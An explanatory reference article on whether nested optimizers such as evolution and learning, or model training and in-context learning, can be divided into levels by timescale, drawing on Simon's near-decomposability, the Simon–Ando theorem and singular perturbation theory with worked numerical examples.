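# Near-decomposability and slow manifolds as grounds for dividing nested optimizers into levels by timescale

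## What would a level be in a system of nested optimizers, and what would make it more than a convention?

Nested optimizers are two or more processes that each improve something by repeated adjustment, where one process sets the conditions in which another runs. In the oldest example, natural selection shapes an animal's nervous system over generations, and the nervous system then adjusts the animal's behaviour through learning within one life. In a newer example, training shapes a language model, which then adapts to each text a user gives it. Writers often describe such systems as having an inner and an outer level. A level here means a group of variables that one can describe largely on its own, with other groups entering only as fixed conditions or averages.

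In both examples one process looks far faster than the other, so speed seems a natural basis for the division. Two bodies of theory might support this idea. One is near-decomposability, the property of a system whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. The economist Herbert Simon (1962) made it part of a general account of hierarchy in *The Architecture of Complexity*. The other is the mathematics of slow manifolds, the surfaces on which a system drifts once its fast variables have settled. We first need to establish what either theory would have to prove.

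### An animal that learns and a model that reads

Rats easily learn to associate stomach illness with an earlier taste, but not with a light or a sound, according to *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*. Each rat learns the association within its own lifetime, but the bias towards taste is older than the rat. The biologists Dunlap and Stephens produced a bias of this kind in fruit flies in the laboratory. For dozens of generations, according to *Origins of Knowledge*, they paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or an odour in the flies' surroundings. Some populations became better at learning about odour than about colour and others the reverse, Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news site, and this matched the pair's model of how reliable each cue had been.

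Selection can also set the amount of learning. In the simulation in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, every individual had 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations, while networks and learning rates evolved. The number of episodes could then mutate for another 50,000 generations, and learning persisted in a broad range of environments even though it took time away from foraging. Midler and Vazquez (2026) treat evolution as setting the initial condition of a network that then learns. So "conditions" can mean a starting state, a rate, a duration or a preference for certain cues.

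A language model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each reduce prediction error, and afterward they usually stay fixed. Yet Brown et al. (2020) reported in *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 could take on new tasks from a few examples in its prompt (the text it receives) without any gradient updates. This is called in-context learning, and it changes only the model's activations, the temporary values it computes while reading.

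The evidence that in-context learning is an optimizer, making repeated adjustments inside the prompt, is good for small regression models and weaker for large language models. Transformers, the standard design for language models, use attention layers to let one part of a text influence another. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues found weights with which a single simplified attention layer changes its data exactly as one step of gradient descent on a regression problem would. When they trained such layers on regression tasks, training arrived at much the same solution. They describe this arrangement as learning on two time scales. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) locates the fast variables in the model's short-term memory, as values specific to one sequence. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively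 Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that training yields the gradient step under a certain condition on the data, but that in general the trained model does not perform plain gradient descent.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave such pairs their usual names in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The base optimizer is the training process, and a mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. They extend the terms to evolution and brains, but call this only an "evocative analogy". Their definition is stricter than the one at the start of this section, which also includes learning without explicit search.

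### Why anyone wants the division

One reason to distinguish levels is to credit a trait to the right process. A fruit fly's wings might lack the usual cross-veins because its development responded to the surroundings, or because selection established the trait. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) describes an experiment by the biologist Conrad Waddington in which the correct explanation changed from the first to the second. Waddington exposed pupae to heat, and a fraction of them grew cross-veinless wings. He bred only from those, and eventually had a line of flies that grew such wings without heat.

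Ku and colleagues looked for the same kind of handover in small transformers, which they trained either to continue a sine curve or to label handwritten characters. They tested the models with prompts whose examples contradicted the current training task, so that relying on the prompt and relying on the weights would produce different answers. Their score is the error relative to the weights' answer, divided by the sum of the errors relative to both answers. It is near 1 when a model relies on the prompt and near 0 when it relies on its weights. When the character labels never changed, models relied on the prompt early in training and gradually shifted to the weights. On the sine task, in a moderately stable environment, they shifted from the weights to the prompt. The score is meaningful only if weights and prompt-driven activations are already treated as distinct.

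The debate over whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly also depends on which process to credit with human abilities. Some writers on AI risk expect such a jump, a "sharp left turn", because the human brain so far outpaced the evolution that built it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human jump came when culture let one generation's learning accumulate in the next, and that AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove. *Natural Induction* raises the question of credit within biology, arguing that where selection operates on the parameters of a developmental network, some of the adaptive competence may come from the network's own dynamics.

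The other reason for dividing the system is to make it tractable, by studying one process while holding the other fixed or averaging over it. *Evolutionary Le Chatelier's Principle* (2026) suggests averaging over a fast process such as learning before deriving how the slower traits and genes respond. In this scheme, learning changes how selection acts on genotypes but doesn't directly alter the genome.

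### Relaxation times and eigenvalues

A state variable is a quantity needed to predict how a system will change, such as a temperature, the frequency of a gene in a population, or one weight in a network. Its rate of change generally depends on other variables as well. At an equilibrium, all the rates are zero. If the equilibrium is stable, the system returns to it after a small push.

In the simplest case, a disturbed variable returns to its settled value at a speed proportional to the distance left. If y is that distance and k is a positive constant, then dy/dt = −ky, and the solution is y(t) = y(0)e^(−kt). After a time 1/k, the distance has shrunk to 1/e of what it was, or about 37 per cent. This is the relaxation time, the time a variable takes to return most of the way to its settled value. A timescale separation is a large ratio between the relaxation times of two groups of variables.

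When variables affect one another, a single variable may no longer have one relaxation time of its own. Take two identical warm metal blocks clamped together in a cool room, and let u and v be their temperatures above the room's. Each loses heat to the air at a rate a and to the other block at a rate b:

du/dt = −au − b(u − v)

dv/dt = −av − b(v − u)

Adding the two equations shows that the sum u + v decays at rate a, and subtracting them shows that the difference u − v decays at rate a + 2b. If a is 0.05 per minute and b is 1 per minute, the sum has a relaxation time of 20 minutes and the difference one of about half a minute. The fast variable is therefore the difference between the blocks, not either block itself. The eigenvalues of this system are −a and −(a + 2b). In any linear system that returns to equilibrium, the eigenvalues (or their real parts, if the system oscillates on the way)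 give the rates at which particular combinations of variables decay. Evolving populations and neural networks are not linear, so their eigenvalues describe only small disturbances close to a resting state.

Relaxation time is different from update frequency, which is how often something changes a variable, whether or not the variable has settled. A controller may readjust a radiator every ten seconds while the house still takes three hours to get most of the way to a new temperature. Someone in a shower who turns the tap once a minute, halving the remaining error each time, makes adjustments one sixth as often. Yet the shower's relaxation time is about a minute and a half, less than a hundredth of the house's, because each adjustment closes much more of the gap.

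The figures people quote for nested optimizers are often counts of updates, but dividing optimizers into levels by relaxation time requires knowing how long each one takes to settle. Pope, for example, assumes two brain updates a second and 20 years to a generation, which gives roughly 1.2 billion updates per brain for each generation of evolution. This count doesn't show whether the brain has settled by the end of the generation, or how many generations a gene frequency needs to settle.

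### Conventional and principled divisions

A division into levels is conventional if another division would serve as well and the choice between them depends only on the describer's purpose, much as people set the length of the week by agreement. It is principled if the system's own dynamics determine it, as the Earth's rotation determines the length of the day.

Writers assign the same processes to different levels, which is some reason to suspect that the levels are conventional. Brown et al., in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, call adaptation to the prompt the inner loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the pretrained model the inner loop and describes the examples in the prompt as guiding the outer loop. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares gradient descent to human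 evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that pre-training falls somewhere between evolution and on-the-spot human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

These disagreements are weaker evidence that levels are only a convention than they seem. Swapping the words "inner" and "outer" doesn't move the line between weights and activations. Buckman and Amodei disagree about how to match the stages of one system to those of another, which is a separate question from whether either system's stages are real.

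Philosophers of biology disagree about whether levels are more than a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) contrasts William Wimsatt, for whom levels are a "deep, non-arbitrary" feature of the natural world, with sceptics who would replace levels with scales such as size or speed. Simon thought it "somewhat arbitrary" where one stops dividing most natural systems into parts.

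### Four tests

The four tests below are original to this reference. To the extent that a criterion fails one of them, the division it produces depends on something other than the system's dynamics, or does not separate optimizers from one another.

1. The criterion returns a definite division. Given a system, it should determine how many levels there are and which variables belong to each. Speed makes this harder than it sounds, because a scale is continuous and levels are discrete, a contrast that the sceptics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy count in favour of scales. Amodei's spectrum, which runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to mere reaction, puts processes in order. An order alone does not determine where to cut.

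2. The division survives a change of variables and units. Counting time in seconds or in generations should not move a boundary, and neither should rewriting the equations. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show how awkward this can get. Let a be an attention layer's output for a query without the prompt's examples, a′ its output with them, and W the weights that come next. Replace W by W + W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖². Applied to a, the new weights give exactly Wa′, so the model answers as if it had read the examples. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to more realistic transformer blocks. The hardware never computes the altered weights, and they differ from query to query. Still, a criterion that assigns prompt adaptation to the fast level merely because it takes place in the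 activations has a problem, since in an equivalent description it takes place in the weights.

3. The criterion comes with an error bound on treating a level alone. To do so is to pretend that everything else stands still or equals its average, and one would like to know how wrong the resulting predictions can be, and over what stretch of time. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* faults an early model by the biologist Harley for turning a population of learners, each responding to the others, into a problem of learning about a fixed, averaged environment. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) has a happier case. Its simulated networks change their weights during each trial, and evolution either discards those changes afterwards or writes them back into the genotype. Learning curves and final performance were much the same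 both ways. That is evidence that inheriting the changes mattered little on those benchmarks, but a measured similarity is not a bound.

4. The levels correspond to the optimizers. Anything that settles has relaxation times, and the two metal blocks have a fast variable and a slow one although nothing in them is improving. For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs and not on its outward behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a designer optimized it for that, and which optimizes nothing itself. A criterion that looks only at speeds could find levels with no optimizer in them, or put two optimizers into one level because they happen to run at similar speeds.

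## When can a system be treated as nearly independent parts?

Herbert Simon's main example is a building, a larger version of the two metal blocks. Its outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. At the start, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. Simon reasons that after several hours the cubicles within any one room will have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ a good deal, and that after several days the whole building will be at almost one temperature.

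Simon describes three rooms divided into a total of eight cubicles, and tabulates how much heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large numbers all fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the table, and the other entries are zero or small. A matrix with this pattern is nearly decomposable. Simon proposes that in the short run, each group of variables behaves almost independently of the others, while in the long run it depends on them only through aggregates such as their average temperatures. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest of the process.

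If the propositions hold, each room is a level in the sense defined earlier, and so is the set of room averages. The proof requires linear equations, and the equations here are linear because heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference.

### The Simon–Ando theorem

The propositions come from a theorem that Simon proved with his graduate student Albert Ando. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), they had economies in mind, where companies trade heavily within a country and lightly across its borders. They wanted to know when an economist may study one part and ignore its weak links to the others.

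The theorem is easiest to follow for a Markov chain, a system that moves between a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities at each step. Let x(t) be the row of probabilities of being in each state at step t, and P the matrix of moving probabilities, so that x(t+1) = x(t)P. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, applied the theorem to computers that run several programs at once. In his form of it, apart from the lettering,

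P = P* + δC

Here P* has square blocks on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so probability never leaves a block. C contains the links between blocks. Its rows sum to zero because any probability that goes to another block is subtracted from transitions within the original block. The small number δ is the coupling strength.

After t steps the chain has applied P t times, so x(t) = x(0)Pᵗ. If the eigenvalues are all different, Pᵗ is a sum of fixed matrices, one for each eigenvalue λ, each multiplied by λᵗ. A term whose eigenvalue is close to 1 lasts for many steps, and a term whose eigenvalue is close to 0 disappears almost at once. Suppose P* has N blocks. Each contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1, since an isolated block keeps all its probability. A small change in a matrix changes its eigenvalues only a little, so weak coupling leaves one eigenvalue at 1, moves N − 1 others slightly below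 it, and hardly affects the rest. The chain then passes through four stages:

1. Short-run motion. The terms with smaller eigenvalues fade, almost exactly as they would if the blocks were isolated.
2. Short-run equilibrium. Those terms have gone, and the N − 1 slow terms have barely started to shrink. Each block has settled internally.
3. Long-run motion. The slow terms shrink. Probability moves between blocks, but the proportions within each block stay nearly constant, so one variable per block is enough.
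4. Long-run equilibrium. Only the term with eigenvalue 1 remains.

The second stage exists because the time the blocks need to settle hardly depends on δ, while the time the slow terms need to fade grows without limit as δ shrinks. A small enough δ therefore makes the gap between the two times as long as we like.

Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, describes the same sequence through the powers of the matrix. After fairly few steps, all the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical, so it no longer matters where in the block the chain started. After many more steps, the blocks in each column become multiples of one another, and eventually the starting block doesn't matter either.

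This theorem applies when δ is small enough, but it gives no general figure for how small. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, explain that some non-zero degree of coupling will meet any standard of approximation short of exactness, and that a stricter standard requires weaker coupling. They also note that the proof strictly covers only linear relations, although Fisher had by then extended the main results to one class of nonlinear systems.

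### A chain with four states

The four-state chain below shows how good the approximation can be. It has two pairs of states, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The links within each pair are 0.40, and the only link between the pairs, which joins states 2 and 3, is 0.02 in each direction.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
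| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Numbering the states in reverse leaves the matrix unchanged, so each eigenvector has one of two forms. For the form (a, b, b, a), the eigenvalue equations are λa = 0.6a + 0.4b and λb = 0.4a + 0.6b, which give λ = 1 and λ = 0.20. For the form (a, b, −b, −a), the second equation becomes λb = 0.4a + 0.56b, which gives λ = 0.58 ± √(0.02² + 0.4²), or about 0.9805 and 0.1795.

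A quantity that shrinks by a factor λ at each step has a relaxation time of −1/ln λ steps. This is about 0.6 of a step for λ = 0.20 and λ = 0.1795, so differences within a pair fade almost immediately. It is about 51 steps for λ = 0.9805, so the difference between the pairs fades much more slowly.

Now replace each pair by its total probability. When a pair has settled, half its probability is in the state next to the link, so it loses 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 of its total to the other pair at each step. The aggregated chain has two states and the rows (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.98, and 0.98 corresponds to a relaxation time of 49.5 steps, about 2.5 per cent too short. If the full chain starts in state 1, the probabilities develop like this:

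| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | First pair | First pair, as the two-state chain predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.482 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.983 | 0.971 |
| 50 | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.157 | 0.152 | 0.691 | 0.682 |
| 250 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.504 | 0.503 |

By step 3, states 1 and 2, the first pair, are nearly equal in probability, and the pair has lost less than 2 per cent of its total. By step 50, much of that probability has left the pair, but the two states are still almost equal.

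Why is the error so small? The two-state chain assumes that a draining pair stays evenly divided. In fact probability leaves only through state 2, so state 2 runs slightly low. During the slow phase it holds 48.75 per cent of the pair's surplus over its final value, not 50 per cent, and the leak is therefore 0.00975 of that surplus per step where the two-state chain has 0.01. The imbalance is roughly proportional to δ, because the strong link keeps refilling state 2. It changes a leak that is itself proportional to δ, so the resulting error is proportional to δ². The exact slow eigenvalue for this family of chains is

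λ = 0.6 − δ + √(0.16 + δ²) ≈ 1 − δ + δ²/0.8

and the two-state chain gives 1 − δ. With δ = 0.02 the difference is 0.0005. Halving the coupling would cut it to a quarter. The 0.8 in the denominator is the distance from 1 to 0.20, which measures how fast a pair settles, so slower pairs would make the error larger.

Some errors are larger. The imbalance within a pair is proportional to δ, and *Near complete decomposability* (1997) gives the general error of Courtois's aggregation method as order δ too. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related accuracy to the maximum coupling and to the conditioning and indecomposability of the groups. Conditioning is roughly how sensitive a group's eigenvalues and eigenvectors are to small changes, and indecomposability is how far the group is from splitting into smaller ones.

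This meets much of the third of the four tests, which requires an error bound. More recently, Michel and Siegle's *Markov Chain Aggregation with Error Bounds on Transient Distributions* also bounds the error over time, by bounding how much an aggregated chain's error can grow at each step. But weak coupling does not automatically give a better guarantee. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) constructs a nearly decomposable chain whose error is as large as a general bound for aggregated chains allows.

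### Strong links can still make a slow group

Under the theorem, strong links within groups and weak links between them are not enough to establish levels. In one counterexample, a line of 100 states replaces each pair from the earlier example, with links of 0.40 between neighbours, and the same link of 0.02 joins the two lines end to end. Every link inside a group is still 20 times as strong as the link between groups.

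But a disturbance at one end of a line reaches the other end only through many small moves, so the slowest difference within an isolated line has a relaxation time of about 2,500 steps. Aggregation predicts about the same time for the difference between the lines, because only a hundredth of a settled line's probability sits next to the link. The lines therefore don't settle internally before the difference between them decays, and the prediction fails badly. The true relaxation time is about 12,100 steps. A uniform line of 200 states with no weak link would take about 10,100, so the supposed boundary has little effect on the slowest motion.

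The theorem still holds in this example, because a sufficiently small δ exists for these lines too, though it is far below 0.02. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020) point out in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* that the permitted coupling can depend on every entry in the diagonal blocks. The time probability takes to escape from a group must be large relative to the time the group takes to settle internally. In the original theorem, the escape time has to exceed the settling time of even the slowest group in the system.

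Yu and colleagues doubt that large, varied networks often satisfy this condition, because such uniformity "has little reason to emerge spontaneously". They instead examine one group at a time, using a walker that moves between states according to the chain's probabilities. Retention is the probability that a walker starting in the group has not left by time t. Mixing measures how little the position of a walker that has not left depends on where it started. The group's severability is the average of retention and mixing. For the pair {1, 2}, it peaks at about 0.98 after three steps. Replacing a group with a single state causes an error at most proportional to one minus the group's severability, with a constant that depends only on the number of states.

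The drawback is that the groups can now overlap or leave some elements out. Yu and colleagues applied the method to a network of word associations, built from the first word that came to people's minds when they were given a cue. "Nature" belonged to five groups, and some words belonged to none.

### Blocks within blocks

The scheme can have more than two levels. Courtois describes a matrix with three sizes of entry. The largest entries lie inside small blocks, the medium-sized ones connect small blocks within the same large block, and the smallest connect the large blocks. Aggregating the small blocks produces a smaller matrix that is also nearly decomposable, so one can repeat the procedure.

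The groups at one level stop behaving independently when the level above begins to move. Each level therefore needs an interval in which its groups have settled and the exchange between them has hardly started. Suppose a link of 0.001 joins an end state of one copy of the four-state chain to an end state of a second copy. A settled copy has a quarter of its probability in its linked state, so aggregation gives a slow eigenvalue of 0.9995. The eight-state system then has relaxation times of under one step within pairs, about 51 steps between pairs, and about 2,000 steps between the two copies.

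Simon finds this pattern in matter, where vibrations within an atomic nucleus are faster than those of the electrons around it, which are faster than those of whole molecules. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, builds many-level hierarchies for networks whose matrices show no neat blocks. Yang sorts the links by order of magnitude and treats each order separately. The boundaries between orders depend on knowledge of the field and on the accuracy the problem requires, much as Simon's cut-off depends on how good an approximation one wants.

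### One process that governs another

Rooms exchange heat in both directions, but in nested optimizers the influence may run mainly one way, from the outer process to the inner one. Ando and Fisher extended the theorem to systems with mainly one-way influence. Their matrices may have large entries on one side of the diagonal blocks if the entries on the other side are small. Courtois explains that one can ignore the weak feedback in the short run and treat it as acting on aggregates in the long run. One example in Fisher and Ando is a series of arms races, in which countries in a later race also respond to the weapons stocks of an earlier one.

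This version is closer to evolution and learning, or to training and prompt adaptation. However, if the feedback is exactly zero, the eigenvalues of the whole system are those of the separate groups. The pattern of links alone then doesn't determine whether the governing group is slower than the governed one, equally fast, or faster.

In the building, by contrast, the weak links produce the slow timescale, and the slow variables are averages of the fast ones. For example, a room's temperature is the mean of its cubicles' temperatures. But a genome is not an average of what animals have learned, and a language model's weights are not an average of its activations. So the theorem in its original form explains a kind of level that nested optimizers don't obviously have. For them, any difference in speed has to come from how each process works.

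### The watchmakers

Simon also thought that near-decomposability matters because evolution should make it common. He argued this with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. If Tempus is interrupted, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, combines ten of those into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones, so when he is interrupted he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

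If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes about nine in ten of his subassemblies. Hora needs 111 subassemblies per watch, but he loses much less work each time he is interrupted. Simon calculates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000, because Simon counts only about five parts per attempt for Hora, though most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten. The factor of two hardly matters, and Simon warns against taking the number seriously as an estimate for biology. He concludes that complex forms evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms along the way, so hierarchies are the complex systems that have had time to appear.

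Simon later applied the theory to the evolution of multicellular organisms (Meyer and Wessell, 2010, *Stochastic Data Clustering*). This later argument is more about improvement than assembly. If an animal's organs affect one another only weakly, selection can improve one without spoiling the rest. The same reasoning appears in an example from 1962. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes about fifty billion billion attempts to open by chance. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, about 500 attempts are enough, because one can set each dial separately.

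The watchmaker story does not establish near-decomposability, because parts that hold together during assembly may still interact strongly in the finished system. Hora's subassemblies are stable on the bench, but in the finished watch the gears of one drive the gears of the next, and a jam in one can stop them all. Simon relies on observation to connect stability during assembly with weak interaction between finished parts. For instance, the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together are around ten times as strong as the hydrogen bonds that can link one molecule to another. He also reports an exception in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy. The later argument does concern interaction, but it shows an advantage for weakly coupled organisms only where selection has the necessary variation to act on.

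Simon himself raised another doubt, that many complex systems without a hierarchy might exist but go unnoticed because people can't observe or understand them well. He thought the evolutionary argument was "at least half the truth" about why the world looks hierarchical, and left the rest open.

Evolution may tend to produce nearly decomposable organisms without being a nearly decomposable process itself. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues tested whether it is one. Their states are genotypes, and each block is a well-adapted genotype together with its close mutants. A population that fits the theorem would settle quickly around these local peaks and move between them slowly. When genotypes change only by point mutation (a change at a single position), a wide range of cases meets the condition for near-decomposability if mutation is rare enough,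 though some meet it only trivially. With recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, they found the condition hard to satisfy.

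## How do fast variables settle and become functions of slow ones?

The Simon–Ando theorem covers only linear equations, and its slow variables are averages or totals of its fast ones. Singular perturbation theory has neither restriction and applies to systems in which one group of variables changes much faster than another. It gives conditions under which the fast variables come to follow the slow ones so closely that one can predict the system from the slow ones alone.

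### The fast problem and the slow problem

The standard form of such a system is

εx′ = f(x, y)

y′ = g(x, y)

Here x is the fast variables, y is the slow ones, and a prime marks a rate of change with time t. The timescale ratio, ε, is a small positive number. Dividing the first equation by ε gives x′ = f/ε, so if ε is 0.01 and f and g are of similar size, x changes about a hundred times as fast as y. In a model of learning within evolution, x could be what animals have learned and y the frequencies of their genes, with f describing learning and g describing selection.

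Few systems of this kind have exact solutions, but setting ε to zero produces two simpler problems, depending on which clock one uses.

In the fast time s = t/ε, the equations become dx/ds = f(x, y) and dy/ds = εg(x, y). When ε = 0, y is constant and x changes according to f alone. This is the fast problem, which in the example is learning with the genes held fixed.

On the original clock, setting ε to zero gives the slow problem, 0 = f(x, y) and y′ = g(x, y). The first equation no longer contains a rate of change and only requires x to be at rest given the present y. If x = x*(y) solves that equation, the slow problem reduces to y′ = g(x*(y), y), which involves only y. Using x*(y) in place of the true x is called the quasi-steady-state approximation. *Computational singular perturbation method for nonstandard slow-fast systems* (Lizarraga and Wechselberger, 2019) notes that biochemists often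 use it to simplify enzyme reactions.

The word "singular" refers to the loss of x's rate of change. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Differential equations with small parameter* describes two resulting difficulties. The slow problem does not allow an arbitrary starting value of x, since x must equal x*(y) from the beginning. Also, f(x, y) = 0 may have several solutions for x, and the slow problem does not determine which one applies.

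The states where f(x, y) = 0 make up the critical manifold. On a graph with y on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical, it is a curve. The fast problem moves the state straight up or down, and the curve is where that motion stops. The slow problem moves the state along the curve.

Whether the fast motion leads to the curve depends on how f changes with x. With several fast variables, the derivatives of f with respect to x form a matrix at each point of the critical manifold. The manifold is normally hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of this matrix has zero real part at any point on the manifold. If all the real parts are negative, the manifold is attracting, and x returns to it exponentially fast after a small disturbance.

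Suppose the fast process is an optimizer, with x following gradient descent on a loss L(x, y), so that f = −∂L/∂x. The critical manifold then consists of the states where the loss has no slope in x. It attracts nearby states wherever the loss curves upward in every x direction. A direction with no curvature would give an eigenvalue of zero and break the condition.

### What Tikhonov and Fenichel proved

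The Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov showed when the slow problem is a good substitute for the full system, in *Systems of differential equations containing small parameters in the derivatives* (1952). Take one solution x*(y) of f(x, y) = 0 that is isolated from any others. The theorem has two main conditions:

- For every y in the region of interest, x*(y) is a stable resting point of the fast problem.
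- The fast problem, with y held at its starting value, carries x from its own starting value to x*(y).

Then, as ε shrinks to zero, the true y(t) approaches the solution of the slow problem at every time from 0 to some fixed T, and the true x(t) approaches x*(y(t)) at every time after 0. Both difficulties disappear because, in the limit, the starting value of x affects only which solution applies. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Frank Hoppensteadt later corrected a small error in the original proof.

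The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* prove a version with explicit error terms. If x starts close enough to x*(y), and the real parts of the eigenvalues all lie below some fixed negative number, then

distance from x to x*(y) ≤ c₁ε + c₂ · (starting distance) · e^(−Kt/ε)

for constants c₁, c₂ and K that do not depend on ε. The second term is the initial settling. It becomes as small as the first after a time of order ε|log ε|.

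The first term remains because x*(y) keeps moving as y changes. x returns toward x*(y) at a speed proportional to the distance between them divided by ε, while the speed of x*(y) doesn't depend on ε, so the two speeds balance at a distance proportional to ε. In an example from the same notes, εx′ = sin y − x and y′ = 1. After the initial settling, x equals (sin y − ε cos y)/(1 + ε²), which is very nearly sin(y − ε). So x roughly equals the value sin y had a time ε earlier.

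The error in y is also of order ε, but its bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with time. The bound is therefore useful for times of order 1 on the slow clock, which is long enough for y to change substantially, but not indefinitely. Hoppensteadt proved a version that holds for unlimited time. *A coordinate-independent version of Hoppensteadt's convergence theorem* (Lax, Seliger and Walcher, 2016) says his conditions are hard to check in particular systems and provides easier ones.

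Neil Fenichel's *Geometric singular perturbation theory for ordinary differential equations* (1979) is about surfaces instead of single solutions. The theorem starts from a piece of the critical manifold that is compact (closed and bounded) and normally hyperbolic. As Jardón-Kojakhmetov and Kuehn (2019), in *A survey on the blow-up method for fast-slow systems*, state it, for every small enough ε there is a slow manifold with these properties:

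- It has the same shape as the critical manifold, up to smooth deformation, and lies at a distance of order ε from it.
- A trajectory that starts on it can leave only through its edges.
- The motion on it approaches that of the slow problem as ε goes to zero.
- It attracts nearby states if the critical manifold does.

When the slow manifold attracts nearby states, each nearby starting state has a partner on the manifold. The trajectories from these two states approach each other exponentially fast, so the system soon behaves as if it had started at the partner state.

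Fenichel's result strengthens the case for calling the slow variables a level. Although x is only approximately a function of y near the critical manifold, it is exactly a function of y on the slow manifold, x = h(y), so the equation y′ = g(h(y), y) has no error there. Someone who knew h could predict the slow variables from their present values alone for as long as the state stayed on the slow manifold.

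In practice one has to approximate h. A trajectory that stays on the surface x = h(y) must satisfy

f(h(y), y) = εh′(y)g(h(y), y)

and one can solve this equation term by term in powers of ε, starting from x*(y). The series usually doesn't converge. The lecture notes show in an example that stopping after about 1/ε terms gives the best result, with an error of roughly e^(−1/ε). At ε = 0.05 that is about two parts in a billion. The slow manifold itself is usually not unique either, but away from the edges the candidates differ by a similarly tiny amount, of order e^(−C/ε) for some positive constant C.

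The standard form assumes that the variables are already sorted into fast and slow, but Fenichel's theorem doesn't require this. Lizarraga and Wechselberger give a model of communication between slime mould cells with four concentrations, all of which take part in fast reactions. Two of these are the concentrations of a free receptor and of the same receptor bound to a signalling molecule. Binding changes both quickly but doesn't change their sum. The sum is a slow variable, like the total temperature of the two metal blocks, even though neither concentration is slow.

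### An example with an exact threshold

Both theorems hold for "small enough" ε, and neither gives a general figure. In the following system one can find the limit exactly:

εx′ = y − x

y′ = −x

The critical manifold is the line x = y. With y fixed, x approaches y with a relaxation time of ε. If x always equalled y, the slow equation would be y′ = −y, and y would decay at rate 1.

To find the slow manifold, try a line x = hy with h constant. On such a line x′ = hy′ = −hx = −h²y. Substituting this into the first equation gives −εh² = 1 − h, and therefore

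h = (1 − √(1 − 4ε))/(2ε)

The other root of the quadratic, with a plus sign before the square root, gives a second line on which the state decays at the fast rate. On both lines y′ = −hy, so h is also the decay rate. For small ε the slow root is about 1 + ε, close to the critical manifold's slope of 1, as Fenichel's theorem requires.

| ε | Slow decay rate | Fast decay rate | Fast rate ÷ slow rate | Shortfall of the predicted slow rate, 1 |
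|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 99.0 | 98 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 8.87 | 7.9 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 3.62 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 0.24 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 50% |

At ε = 0.25 the two lines merge. Above that value, 1 − 4ε is negative and the rates are complex, so x and y oscillate as they decay. The state spirals around the origin and crosses every line through it, so x is no longer a function of y and there is no slow line.

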